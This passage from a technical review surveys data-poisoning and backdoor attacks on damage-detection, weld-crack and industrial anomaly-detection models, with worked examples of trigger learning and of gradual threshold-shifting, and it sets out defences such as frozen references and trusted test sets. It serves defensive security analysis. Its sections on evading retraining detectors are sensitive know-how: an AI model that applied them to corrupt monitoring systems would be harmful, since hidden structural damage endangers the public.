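All the forged tests in the worked example have false failure loads. An attacker can shift a label by any amount in regression, but in a classifier mainly has to choose which records to flip. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far less harmful than well-chosen ones, though finding the best set is computationally intractable, so attackers have to rely on heuristics. An owner who tests a damage classifier by flipping labels at random will therefore probably underestimate the harm an attacker could do.

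Checking the labels can reveal a label flip, but clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and showed how such an attack works on images. The attacker picks one target, such as a particular photograph of a fish that they want the model to classify as a dog. They then slightly alter ordinary photographs of dogs so that the network's internal description of them resembles its description of the fish. A reviewer still sees dogs and correctly labels the photographs "dog". Training on them leads the network to classify images with similar internal descriptions as dogs, including the fish.

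The attack succeeded every time when the victim retrained only the network's last layer. Retraining the whole network also changed its internal description of the images, and 50 altered images then gave success rates of up to 60 per cent. The attacker had to know the network and its parameters but not the rest of the training data. A firm that downloads a well-known public model and retrains only its last layer on crack photographs is close to the first case.

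*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) adds that these attacks are also hard to notice because they involve no trigger and the model performs as well as before on everything else. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) gives some theoretical support for the last point. It proves that an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples cannot raise a classifier's overall error rate by much, but can still cause specific mistakes. The proof assumes that some rule available to the model labels every example correctly. The paper notes that for noisier data, it is unclear how best to define "clean-label".

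In strength tests, nominally identical columns fail at different loads. An attacker could exploit this scatter without falsifying anything, by contributing only results from the stronger columns. An audit of each record would find nothing false, but the model would still overestimate strength.

Altering the inputs is more direct. If the largest column's recorded size in the ten unaltered tests is changed from 10 to 8, and its failure load is left at the true value of 100, the slope rises to 10.46, as much as if someone had raised that load to about 118. An engineer who compares the failure load with the testing machine's log will find that they match. In a real table, the altered input might be a concrete strength entered lower than the laboratory measured, which makes the column appear to carry the same load with weaker concrete. The inputs of a capacity dataset therefore need checking as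 well as the labels.

### The missing test on a structural design model

A search of one large preprint archive for poisoning tests on structural surrogate models returned none. The closest candidate among the experiments above used a dataset named "concrete", one of 26 that Müller and colleagues tested. It has 1,030 records and eight inputs, the same size as a well-known public table of concrete mixes and their compressive strengths. The paper does not describe the dataset and shows its result only as one line among many in a graph. Even if it is that table, it covers the strength of a material, not the capacity of a beam or column. For now, the argument that poisoning threatens design models relies on experiments with data from medicine, lending, housing and energy use.

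The basic mechanism should carry over, because design models also learn by minimising error over a table of records, but the size of the effect might differ. Existing models could be used to test this. Gallet, Liew and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for structural design models of continuous beam systems*, trained a neural network to predict the steel section that each beam needs directly from spans and loads, with an average error of 1.6 per cent, and published both the dataset and the training script. A poisoned record in that dataset would pair a heavy load with too light a section. Unlike a column test result, it would be easy to check, because an engineer can recalculate whether the section is adequate.

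If teams shared datasets, one forged record could reach more models. Most teams now build their own data for each project. In *BridgeNet*, Bleker, Güneş and D'Acunto (2025) describe this as an obstacle to progress and release 20,000 computer-generated bridge structures for anyone to train on. These structures suit early design because they leave out bending and realistic loading. Engineers would normally analyse a chosen scheme properly later. A shared dataset for final sizing would be a more serious target.

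Some surrogates also depend heavily on a few records. *A surrogate-based approach to accelerate the design and build phases* (2025) describes one for reinforced concrete railway bridges that uses Kriging, a method that estimates a new result mainly from the nearest known ones. Its developers want to run as few finite element simulations as possible, so they need high precision near the failure boundary, where designs change from safe to unsafe. An attacker would probably target the same region, because a forged result there could shift the boundary so that the model classes an unsafe design as safe. Predictions for designs far from the boundary would hardly change.

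## Hidden triggers in damage-detection models

A forged column test distorts every prediction the model makes for similar columns, but a backdoor is harder to discover because the model gives the wrong answer only when the trigger is present. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by adding a small number of poisoned records to the training data. In its experiments, the models assigned the attacker's chosen label to more than 90 per cent of inputs with the trigger.

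### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose a bridge's damage classifier uses two numbers from each recording. One is d, the percentage by which a natural frequency has dropped. The other is t, which is 1 if the recording contains a certain faint tone and 0 if it does not. The classifier calculates

score = d − 1 + v·t

and returns "damaged" if the score is above 0. Healthy recordings in this example have d = 0, damaged ones have d = 2, and training chooses the value of v.

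No clean recording contains the tone, so v doesn't affect any prediction and could take any value. The attacker then adds the tone to some recordings of damage and labels them "healthy". To fit these recordings, training must bring 2 − 1 + v below 0, so v must fall below −1. Suppose it ends up at −3.

| Recording | d | t | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tone | 0 | 0 | −1 | healthy |
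| Damaged, no tone | 2 | 0 | 1 | damaged |
| Damaged, with tone | 2 | 1 | −2 | healthy |
| Badly damaged, with tone | 5 | 1 | 1 | damaged |

The classifier misses ordinary damage when the trigger tone is present, but otherwise gives exactly the same scores as before the attack. Because it adds up its inputs, a large enough frequency drop still outweighs the trigger. A neural network does not have to combine its inputs this way, so it could learn to return "healthy" however bad the damage is.

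The same trigger works on every recording, whereas the evasion attack by Champneys and colleagues needed a separate change for each signal.

An attacker who cannot change labels could add the tone to healthy recordings instead. These recordings score −1 + v, which is below 0 even when v is 0, so the classifier gets them right without using the tone. Training therefore does little to link the tone with "healthy". To plant a clean-label backdoor, the attacker also has to make the usual signs of a healthy structure harder to learn from.

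### A spot of light that hides weld cracks

In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues studied this problem in a model that detects cracks in steel during laser welding. Their attacker could alter the training data but did not know the model or control its training, so the attack was data poisoning in the strict sense. They welded stainless-steel sheets 1 mm thick, pulled on them during welding to make some crack, and filmed each weld at 778 frames a second. Before any attack, the model classified 99.26 per cent of frames correctly.

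The trigger was a soft spot of light that the researchers added to the frames digitally. They chose light because a lamp could easily shine on a weld by accident, so a reviewer would have little reason to suspect it. In one version of the attack, they added the spot to a video of cracking and changed its label to "no crack". These frames made up about 2 per cent of the training data. The model then missed 94 per cent of crack frames that contained the spot, but still classified about 99 per cent of clean frames correctly.

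When Huo and colleagues kept the labels correct and added the light only to normal frames, the attack worked poorly. It succeeded once they also changed the contrast of those frames, which made the usual features harder for the model to use, so it relied more on the light. This version needed far more poisoned data, between 40 and 50 per cent, to reach a similar success rate.

The success rate is measured per frame, but a welding engineer cares about whether the system catches a cracked weld. In the plotted example, both poisoned models detected the crack a little over 100 frames late, or about a sixth of a second at 778 frames a second. A system that raises an alarm at the first frame classified as a crack would still have raised one, even though the models missed nearly all the crack frames during the delay.

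Light is one of many possible triggers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) groups triggers for image models into small patches, faint patterns blended into the image, natural features of the scene such as the colour of someone's clothing, and transformations of the image. A reviewer might notice a strange patch on a photograph of concrete, but would be unlikely to suspect an inspector's yellow jacket.

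### The CEA-List experiment

Researchers at CEA-List, a French public research institute, used a real object as the trigger in what they describe as the first experimental demonstration of its kind. The work was part of KINAITICS, an EU-funded project on AI-related attacks that have physical effects. The fullest technical account is *Deceiving Defect Detection*, a set of slides with preliminary results for a workshop in Paris on 17 September 2025.

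The team monitored a metal plate with a ring of piezoelectric sensors. A piezoelectric material changes shape under a voltage and produces a voltage when something deforms it, so the same kind of device can send waves through a plate and detect them. A defect scatters the waves. The team's neural network took the measurements in the form of an image and estimated the defect's position (x, y) and its radius r. Training minimised the error

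L = (x − x̂)² + (y − ŷ)² + β·(r − r̂)²

where the hats mark the network's estimates and β sets how much the radius counts. The team had 1,810 simulated images and 272 measured ones. Without an attack, the network's estimates of the radius were wrong by 1.51 mm on average.

For the attack, the team made a second set of images that contained the trigger. They kept the true position of each defect but changed its radius to 0. They wanted the network to still detect the defect but estimate its radius at less than 1 mm, the size below which the owner would not need to act.

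The researchers do not state a poisoning rate, but the second set was as large as the first, which implies that about half of the training examples were poisoned. Anyone who reviewed such a dataset would find each defect listed twice, once with its real size and once with none. The experiment therefore fits a dishonest supplier who trains the model and hands over only the finished product much better than it fits an intruder who alters a few records.

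The team first added digital triggers to the images. A static trigger brought the estimated radius below 1 mm in 98.2 per cent of cases, and a dynamic trigger, which varies from image to image, did so in 85.7 per cent.

### Why a real object is harder to use

A digital trigger replaces part of the image and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·T

Here x is the original image, T is the trigger pattern, and M is 1 for the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 for all others. The attacker knows exactly what the model will receive, but must be able to alter data between the sensors and the model whenever the backdoor is needed.

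With a physical trigger, the attacker only has to reach the structure. The difficulty is that the waves in the plate meet both the object and the defect, so that

measured signal = signal from the sound plate + effect of the defect + effect of the object + effect of waves that meet both

The last part changes with the positions of the object and the defect. The pattern the object adds to the signal therefore varies, and the object also distorts the evidence of the defect.

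This distortion interfered with training. The network had to find the same position from a clean image and from one that the object had changed, and the conflict made its position estimates worse. The researchers solved this by removing position from the error for the poisoned images, which left only

γ·β·(0 − r̂)²

where γ sets how much the poisoned images count. The network now had to learn just one thing from them, to report a radius of zero. An attacker who can only alter data cannot change the error formula, so the results with the physical trigger assume control of the training process as well.

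Even with that control, the attack worked only about half the time. The object reduced the estimated radius of every defect, but only 51.8 per cent of the estimates fell below 1 mm. The attack succeeded when the object and the defect were both far enough from the ring of sensors, and failed when one hid the other, so an attacker needs to know roughly where the defect is before placing the object. An owner hiding a crack that an inspector had already found would know this, but an outsider who planted the backdoor years before any damage appeared would not.

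The backdoor also made the network less accurate on clean data, though the researchers call the degradation slight. The poisoned versions estimated position about as well as the original, but their average error in radius rose from 1.51 mm to between 1.54 and 2.06 mm. The highest error, apparently for the physical trigger, is a 36 per cent increase.

Some of the 51.8 per cent may not be due to the backdoor. The 1 mm threshold is smaller than the clean network's average error, so the clean network could also have put some small defects below the threshold, and an object on the plate might have added to its errors. The slides contain no test of the clean network with the object in place. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026), a study of models that forecast sensor readings, shows why such a test matters. In one attack on traffic data, poisoned models gave the attacker's result in 78.7 per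 cent of cases with the trigger and in 18.2 per cent without it. Triggers also affected models trained only on clean data, and for one type of attack this effect was slightly larger than that of the backdoor.

Physical triggers lose some of their effect in other fields too. Objects such as stickers and T-shirts can work well against image models, but the results depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. The loss was smaller with sound. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) used a siren as the trigger. A speech recogniser got 99.9 per cent of words wrong when they added the siren digitally, and 81 to 83 per cent when they played it through a loudspeaker.

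### What the newer results leave open

In June 2026 the institute reported much higher success rates for the attacks. According to CEA-List's *SHM*, a short article for general readers, the physical attack now succeeded in more than 80 per cent of cases and the digital one in more than 90 per cent, while the model behaved normally on ordinary data.

The article does not explain the rise from 51.8 per cent. In their slides, the researchers had suggested a training method that automatically balances errors on clean and poisoned data, which may have helped. They also wrote that an attacker who knows where to put the object can reach a high success rate. If the newer figure covers only well-placed objects, the attack itself may have changed little.

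The team was preparing a conference paper when the article appeared. Until they publish it, outsiders cannot tell how many physical tests the 80 per cent is based on, what the object was, what share of the training data was poisoned, or whether the attacker still had to change the error formula. The workshop in Paris did not require a full paper either; its web page, *Adversarial Threats on Real Life Learning Systems* (Workshop on Machine Learning Security, 2025), invited researchers to apply with an abstract of up to 300 words.

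The project's own reports add little detail. CORDIS's *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's summary of the project, confirms that the object suppressed alarms in a public demonstration and adds that the model detected defects again after defensive retraining. It gives no figures for either result. Marcheschi, Pisani and Dalmiani (2026), in *From Simulation to Healthcare*, describe the application as detecting defects in rails and call the countermeasures highly effective, also without figures. However, both CEA-List accounts describe a plate rather than a railway system.

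The result may not apply to bridges. Waves sent through a plate respond to small objects, which is why they can reveal small defects. Many bridge monitoring systems track the natural frequencies of the whole structure, and an object that someone could carry onto a bridge would hardly change those. An attacker would need a different trigger, such as the vibrating device suggested earlier, and no one has published a test of one.

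### Attackers who take part in training

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) studied a similar threat to power grids. They simulated faults on the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard computer model of a local electricity network (a bus is a point where lines or equipment connect). Their detector compares the state of the network with written descriptions of possible conditions and picks the closest match. It can report where the voltage is too high or too low.

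Their trigger is a small change to the readings that varies with the readings themselves. A second network, the trigger generator, produces this change, and the researchers trained it together with the detector. During training, the generator altered only fault-free examples, which kept their correct labels. To hide a real fault later, the attacker passes its readings through the generator, and the detector reports no fault.

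The detector's accuracy on clean data fell from 0.87 to 0.84, or three more errors in every hundred cases. The lower figure is an average over tests with 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the training examples poisoned, so it does not show the loss at 10 per cent alone. Jean and Kuniyilh conclude that the attack works even at 10 per cent, the smallest share they tried, and grows stronger as the share rises. They present these results only as graphs of the detector's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, and give no attack success rate.

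The study assumes a powerful attacker who can take part in training, or at least submit data and see the resulting error, and who also controls some of the points that send readings to the detector. Such an attacker could hide a fault more simply by replaying readings from a normal day. The backdoor would be worth the extra effort mainly if other checks would catch a replay but miss a small change to the readings.

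In federated learning, every participant helps train the shared model. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a backdoor in one such model, which predicts engine failures from sensor readings. The trigger was a reading from one temperature sensor 3.5 standard deviations below normal, which is rare but physically possible. The trigger made the model treat engines as healthy in 94.9 per cent of cases on average, while the error on clean data rose by less than 2 per cent.

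This trigger worked because the model already used temperature to estimate the engine's condition. It learned to treat a very cold reading as a sign that the engine was far from failure. A bridge model could have the same weakness if it uses temperature to explain changes in frequency. An attacker might train it to treat any frequency drop as harmless when one thermometer gives an unusually hot reading, and could later produce that reading by placing a heat source beside the thermometer. An operator who saw the reading might well blame the weather or a faulty sensor.

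Some triggers do not appear in the sensor data. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) activated a backdoor in an image classifier by using an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the chip that ran it, so an operator who inspected the input would have found nothing unusual.

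## Gradual poisoning of monitoring systems that keep retraining

The owner of a monitoring system often keeps retraining its model while the system runs, adding recent recordings to the old ones. An attacker who controls a sensor can supply false recordings that gradually change what the model classifies as normal, in steps too small to raise an alarm. The attacker doesn't need access to the archive, because the owner's software adds the false recordings to it.

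### Why owners retrain

Even without an attack, drift in the data gradually makes a monitoring model out of date. The causes include weather, traffic, aging materials and sensor replacement. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), a review, adds sensor damage. A model trained only on summer recordings may raise false alarms throughout its first winter.

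Yan's bridge-monitoring design refreshes the alarm threshold on a schedule. It also periodically retrains the model, sending the new version to 10 per cent of the monitoring computers, then to half, then to all of them. The threshold is the median error score plus 2.5 standard deviations. If the refresh uses recent recordings, an attacker could raise the threshold by making the scores more scattered, without touching the model.

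Retraining can hide damage even without an attacker. If a slowly growing crack lowers a natural frequency a little each month, a model that retrains every month may classify each new value as normal. An attacker who poisons the training data gradually produces the same effect deliberately.

### How the detector learns a false normal

Many of these systems use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each signal and uses the rebuilding error as a score, as Yan's detector does. *Detecting the Unexpected* (2026) describes an autoencoder for bridges. The network was trained only on normal signals, so it rebuilds unusual ones with larger errors.

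Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, set out a typical version for industrial plants. The detector reads a short sequence of values from several sensors and rebuilds it. At each moment it takes the largest error among the sensors. To avoid reacting to brief spikes, it raises an alarm only if that error stays above a threshold τ throughout a window, such as the last ten readings:

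alarm if min over the window of ( max over the sensors of |rebuilt value − real value| ) > τ

Readings that raise no alarm go into the training data for the next round. This rule keeps obviously false readings out, but it also makes the next model's training data depend on the current model. If an attacker shifts the current model slightly, the next round of false readings can be slightly further from the true values without raising an alarm.

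Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the mathematics for a much simpler detector, which stores only the average of past data, c, and raises an alarm when a new value lies further than a distance r from it. In one version, each accepted value x moves the average by

c′ = c + (x − c) / n

where n is the size of the model's memory. The attacker's best move is to send a value exactly r away from the current average, which the detector only just accepts, and then do the same from the new average.

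Suppose a detector accepts a recording if the bridge's natural frequency is within 1 per cent of the average of the n recordings it keeps, and n is 100. The attacker wants it to accept a future drop of 3 per cent, so the average must first fall by 2 per cent. Each false recording lowers the average by 0.01 per cent, so 200 recordings are enough. If the detector instead keeps every recording it has accepted, n grows and each false recording lowers the average by less.

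| Shift in the average | False recordings needed, memory fixed at 100 | False recordings needed, starting with 100 and keeping all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 170 |
| 2% | 200 | about 640 |
| 5% | 500 | about 14,800 |

Keeping all the old data therefore gives strong protection, but it also stops the model from following genuine drift, which was the reason for retraining. A model retrained each month on only the latest month's data could move by the full 1 per cent every time, so the attacker would need only two rounds.

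The table assumes that every new recording is false. Kloft and Laskov proved that capping the attacker's share of the data also limits how far the average can shift, because honest recordings keep pulling it back. In the bridge example, an attacker who supplies a fifth of the recordings can move the average by at most 0.25 per cent, and one who supplies half can move it by at most 1 per cent. A larger share could move the average further, but honest recordings would then start to raise alarms. The cap offers less protection against a hijacked sensor than against an outsider who adds data to a shared stream, because the hijacker supplies all of that sensor's readings.

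### Three studies of industrial detectors

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) describe *Can't Boil This Frog* as the first study of poisoning against autoencoder detectors that keep retraining. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset records 51 sensor and equipment values every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. Typically, the attacker makes a sensor report a low water level in a full tank, so the control system keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector receives the same false reading, so the attacker has to train it beforehand to accept that reading.

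The researchers tried two ways of designing the false data. The interpolation attack starts from the normal signal and moves towards the signal the attacker eventually wants to send, taking a smaller step whenever the detector would raise an alarm. The back-gradient attack retraces the training to estimate how a change in the false data would alter the trained detector, then picks changes that reduce the error on the planned attack. Both assume the attacker knows the detector, its settings and its retraining schedule.

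The detector resisted poisoning better than Kravchik and Shabtai had expected from work on images and malware. Of ten recorded attacks, they could hide only four, and only after making them smaller. One of the four needed no poisoning, because the reduced version was already below the alarm threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked the other three, and halving the threshold blocked the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the detector was hard to poison because the readings of a real process are physically linked, and because a small network has few parameters that can be distorted without spoiling its predictions for normal data.

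A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported very different results for the same plant. It tested seven attacks on the tank-level sensors against detectors that read sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps. Poisoning by interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and sequence length, and hid all seven attacks from the detector with the shortest sequences. Back-gradient poisoning succeeded in 20.

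Much of the difference may come from the choice of attacks. The team dropped three attacks on pressure and flow sensors, none of which they had managed to hide in 2020. They also replaced the recorded attack data, which lacked the true readings behind the false ones, with simulated attacks made by applying similar changes to normal data. No simulated change was larger than the sensor's whole normal range, whereas the false level in one of the original recordings had reached 1.8 on a scale where normal readings ended at 1. The paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the two results are compatible. Poisoning can hide moderate false readings much more easily than extreme ones.

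The successful interpolation attacks took between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, but each sample is a long stretch of signal that covers at least one full cycle of the process, and the attacker often had to supply more data than the original training set contained. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could teach the detector to accept almost anything the network could output. In practice, genuine drift in the signal would gradually erase the effect, and a long attack gives operators more time to notice it.

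The 2022 study by Kravchik and colleagues added two more water datasets and, more importantly, a running simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Unlike recorded data, a working plant reacts to a false reading. Its controllers open and close valves, which disturbs other sensors and can shut the plant down before the attacker is ready. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns.

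They hid all four of their attacks after 4 to 11 poisoned samples. The detector had raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack without poisoning. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks, and for the fourth it raised alerts only immediately before the shutdown, too late to give the operators early warning.

Few real attackers could prepare this thoroughly. For one of the four attacks, the shutdown predictor used data on 19,537 cases, and nobody could run that many trials on a working plant unnoticed. The attacker also needs to know the type of detector. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different kind of neural network, although it reduced that network's error by a similar amount.

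The threat also changes on a bridge, where there is usually no control system to deceive. Someone with permanent control of a sensor could replay old recordings of the undamaged bridge and would have no reason to poison the model. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who will lose access before the damage appears, such as a contractor near the end of a maintenance contract. That person has to make the model accept the future damage while still accepting recordings of the undamaged bridge, because the sensor will go back to sending those once the person loses access. Each later round of retraining on genuine data would weaken the poisoning's effect.

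### What the 2026 studies add

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, also used the SWaT data but tested a simpler threat. They assumed that false records were already in the archive when the owner trained the model, so the attacker did not have to get them past an earlier version of it. They added recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1 to 10 per cent, and compared 11 types of detector.

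An autoencoder that reads 30 time steps at once scored best on clean data, with an F1 of 0.88. When randomly chosen attack recordings made up 1 per cent of its training data, its F1 fell to 0.44. The F1 of an autoencoder that reads one time step at a time fell more gradually, to 0.57 at 10 per cent. This seems to conflict with the earlier studies, in which longer sequences usually made poisoning harder. But the two autoencoders were tested somewhat differently, and nobody had designed the added recordings to deceive a particular model.

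Principal component analysis, the simpler method that Yan's bridge detector uses, never lost more than 0.05. But it was also less sensitive, missing 31 per cent of attack readings even when trained on clean data. An owner who picks a detector for its stability may therefore miss more damage in everyday use in order to guard against a rare attack. Ozbek and colleagues set every alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled data that included attacks, data that few bridge owners have.

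*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to pass the error check itself. The victim collects sensor data to design a controller and first checks whether some plausible model of the system can explain the readings. The attacker mixes the readings from different sensors by the same fixed rule at every moment. The altered readings still agree with one another, so they pass the check, but they fit a model that does not match the real system.

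Tsuboi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a rule leaves the anomaly score exactly the same whatever the data. In their simulation, the score stayed almost zero, yet the resulting controller made the system strongly unstable. An older attack that changed the data by a similar amount did less harm and raised the score to about 22,000.

This attacker can alter all the measurements of the system's state and knows both the true system and the defender's check, which is a lot to assume. In the proof, the mixing rule also works only if the defender would have considered the false system possible. The more an engineer knows independently about a structure's mass and stiffness, the fewer false versions of it will pass the check.

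### Why speed is a poor sign of an attack

In joint guidance from May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies say that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be poisoning. This may well hold for intruders who want quick results.

The rule fails against gradual poisoning when a monitoring system retrains only on accepted data. The alarm threshold keeps abrupt false readings out of the training data, but gradual changes get through. The guidance also recommends regular retraining on current data to correct drift. An operator who mistakes gradual poisoning for drift and retrains will therefore train the model on the poisoned data, as the attacker intended.

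Abrupt changes in the signals often have innocent causes, such as a new sensor or a repair. The guidance lists a data source switching from miles to kilometres as an example of drift.

Engineers can check whether evidence independent of the suspect sensor explains the change. The temperature record, for example, can explain a frequency that falls as the deck warms up and recovers when it cools. If a frequency falls by 0.1 per cent a month for a year whatever the weather, the cause could be damage, a failing sensor or an attack, and an engineer should find out which before using the recordings to retrain the model.

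### Comparing with something the attacker cannot move

The most direct defence against small steps is a frozen reference model, a copy that the owner trains once on checked data and never updates. The working model keeps adapting, and the software scores each new recording against both models. In the bridge example, the first false recording is 1 per cent from the original average and the second is 1.01 per cent from it. The working model accepts both, but a frozen copy with the same limit would raise an alarm at the second.

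Natural drift makes gradual poisoning harder to detect with a frozen model. If the seasons alone move the frequency by 4 per cent, a frozen model with a 1 per cent limit will raise alarms for much of the year, and one with a 4 per cent limit will miss the 3 per cent drop. The owner can reduce this problem by comparing recordings made under similar conditions. When Yan tested the detector on the KW51 railway bridge, he compared January 2019 with January 2020 so that temperature effects would not be mistaken for a structural change. A full set of seasonal references takes at least a year to collect, and if someone has poisoned that year's data, the frozen model will preserve the error. After a genuine repair, someone has to approve a new reference, and that decision needs protection too.

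Small deviations from a frozen model can also be added up over time, a method called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S′ = max(0, S + deviation − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from accumulating. With an allowance of 0.5 per cent, each recording that is 0.8 per cent off adds 0.3 to the total, which reaches 3 after ten recordings. Recordings that are 0.4 per cent off add nothing, however many there are.

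A careful attacker can exploit that blind spot. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tested a check of this type on training data for simulated robots. On one task, the check separated clean data from aggressively poisoned data fairly well, scoring 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored only 0.509 against poisoning designed to be stealthy. A frozen reference therefore limits how far an attacker can move the data, but it does not reliably detect an attacker who stays within that limit.

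Some systems use a second learned model to recognise drift, and an attacker might try to poison that as well. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found that adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less successful, because the retrained drift detector placed the attacker's files further from the harmless ones. This result may not hold for vibration data.

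Before using each retrained model, the owner can test it on a trusted set, a small body of data whose origin and labels someone has checked independently. The set must include recordings that should raise an alarm. The attacks by Kravchik and colleagues are designed to avoid false alarms on normal data, so a poisoned model would pass a test that used only healthy recordings. Real recordings of damage are rare, but an engineer could shift the frequencies of healthy ones by 3 per cent and check that every new version of the model still raises an alarm. If one version does not, the owner can go back to the previous one.

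Additional sensors help if the software compares their readings. A loss of stiffness that changes a bridge's natural frequency should appear at every accelerometer that picks up that vibration, so a shift at only one is suspicious. Yan's detector scores each sensor's signal separately and would not detect the mismatch. Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side, one reading short sequences and the other longer ones, and counted an alarm from either as a detection. For the larger of two simulated attacks, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone, and 62 against the pair. That test used artificial signals and only the interpolation attack.

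Two detectors are not independent if they read the same hijacked sensor. Kravchik and colleagues warn that duplicate sensors protect against faults better than against attackers, because they usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. A bridge owner could get a more independent check by sending a technician once a year with a portable accelerometer that never connects to the monitoring network.

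## How few poisoned records are needed, and why accuracy tests miss them

Developers usually judge a classifier by its overall accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. An attacker can worsen the classifier's performance on one rare class, sometimes by altering a few dozen training records, while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

### Forty-eight trucks relabelled as cars

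Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to identify vehicles by their sound. The data were about 9,600 clips of single vehicles, recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4 per cent of the clips and trucks only 2.7 per cent, or about 260 clips. When trained on correct labels, the network correctly identified 87.6 per cent of the test clips.

Dahme then changed the labels of 48 truck clips in the training data to "car", left the sound alone, and trained the network again. Averaged over three training runs, the new network labelled 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was still 87.6 per cent.

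Dahme also tried to turn the attack into a backdoor by adding a small white square to the spectrogram (an image of a sound's pitch and loudness over time) of each relabelled clip. The network misread 94.87 per cent of test trucks both with and without the square, so the trigger added nothing. Dahme's explanation is that trucks were so rare that the false labels alone kept the network from learning what a truck sounds like. Damaged recordings are also rare, so an attacker who can edit the labels of a damage classifier may not need a trigger either. But the model then fails all the time, which makes the fault easier to find.

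### The most that overall accuracy can fall

Overall accuracy is an average over the classes, weighted by their size. If one class makes up a share β of the test data, then

A = β·a + (1 − β)·b

where a is the accuracy on that class and b is the accuracy on everything else. If an attack lowers a to a′ and leaves b unchanged, then

fall in A = β·(a − a′) ≤ β

because a cannot exceed 1 and a′ cannot be less than 0. Overall accuracy can therefore fall by at most the class's share of the test data, whatever the model or the method of attack. For the trucks, that is 2.7 percentage points.

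Damage is often much rarer than trucks. Suppose a detector correctly labels 99 per cent of recordings from healthy structures and 90 per cent of those from damaged ones, and poisoning then makes it miss all the damage.

| Damaged share of the test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.1% | 89.1% | 9.0 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 98.99% | 98.90% | 0.09 |

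In the second row, a program that always answered "healthy" would score 99.0 per cent, slightly more than the working detector. If the test set contains no damage, β is 0 and this kind of poisoning cannot lower the score. A score calculated only on the damaged recordings would fall from 90 per cent to zero in every row.

Averages can hide targeted errors in capacity models too. Hoang and colleagues collected data on jacketed columns, and their model's average error was 177 kN. In a test set of 21 columns, a fifth of that data, an extra error of 500 kN on one column would raise the average by at most 24 kN. Unlike the fall in accuracy, this rise has no fixed limit, so a large enough error would still stand out.

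### Weak points in the truck experiment

The 48 false labels are 0.5 per cent of all the clips, but the training data contained only about 182 trucks, so Dahme relabelled roughly 26 per cent of them. Dahme acknowledges that the attack succeeded partly because the class was small. Relabelling the same share of a class with 18,000 training examples would take more than 4,700 false labels.

The unchanged accuracy is also hard to explain. A rate of 94.87 per cent matches 37 trucks out of 39. If trucks were as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, the test set held about 1,440 clips, and 37 new errors should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Dahme estimates a drop of about 2.9 points, but the reported drop is zero.

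Something must have offset those errors. The poisoned network may have correctly identified some cars that the clean one had mistaken for trucks. Or the clean network may already have labelled many trucks as buses or trams, in which case the attack did less harm than it seems, because it mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. The attack success rate would not show this, because it counts only trucks labelled as cars. A breakdown of the results by class would show which explanation is right, but Dahme does not give one.

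The largest attack poisoned 2 per cent of the data, which required 192 relabelled trucks. The training data contained only 182, and Dahme does not explain the difference. If every training truck was relabelled as a "car", the network could not have learned to recognise trucks. Even so, its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, to 86.4 per cent. Such a small fall could also mean that the network trained on clean data was already poor at recognising trucks.

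Dahme overstates the result by calling attacks on rare classes "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors overall accuracy. The bound limits how far accuracy can fall, but it does not prove that nobody would notice the fall. With 1,440 test clips, the standard error of an accuracy near 87.6 per cent is about 0.9 points, so someone comparing the model with a clean one would probably notice a fall of 2.6 points. But the owner of a poisoned model usually has no clean version, and 85 per cent would look like an ordinary score.

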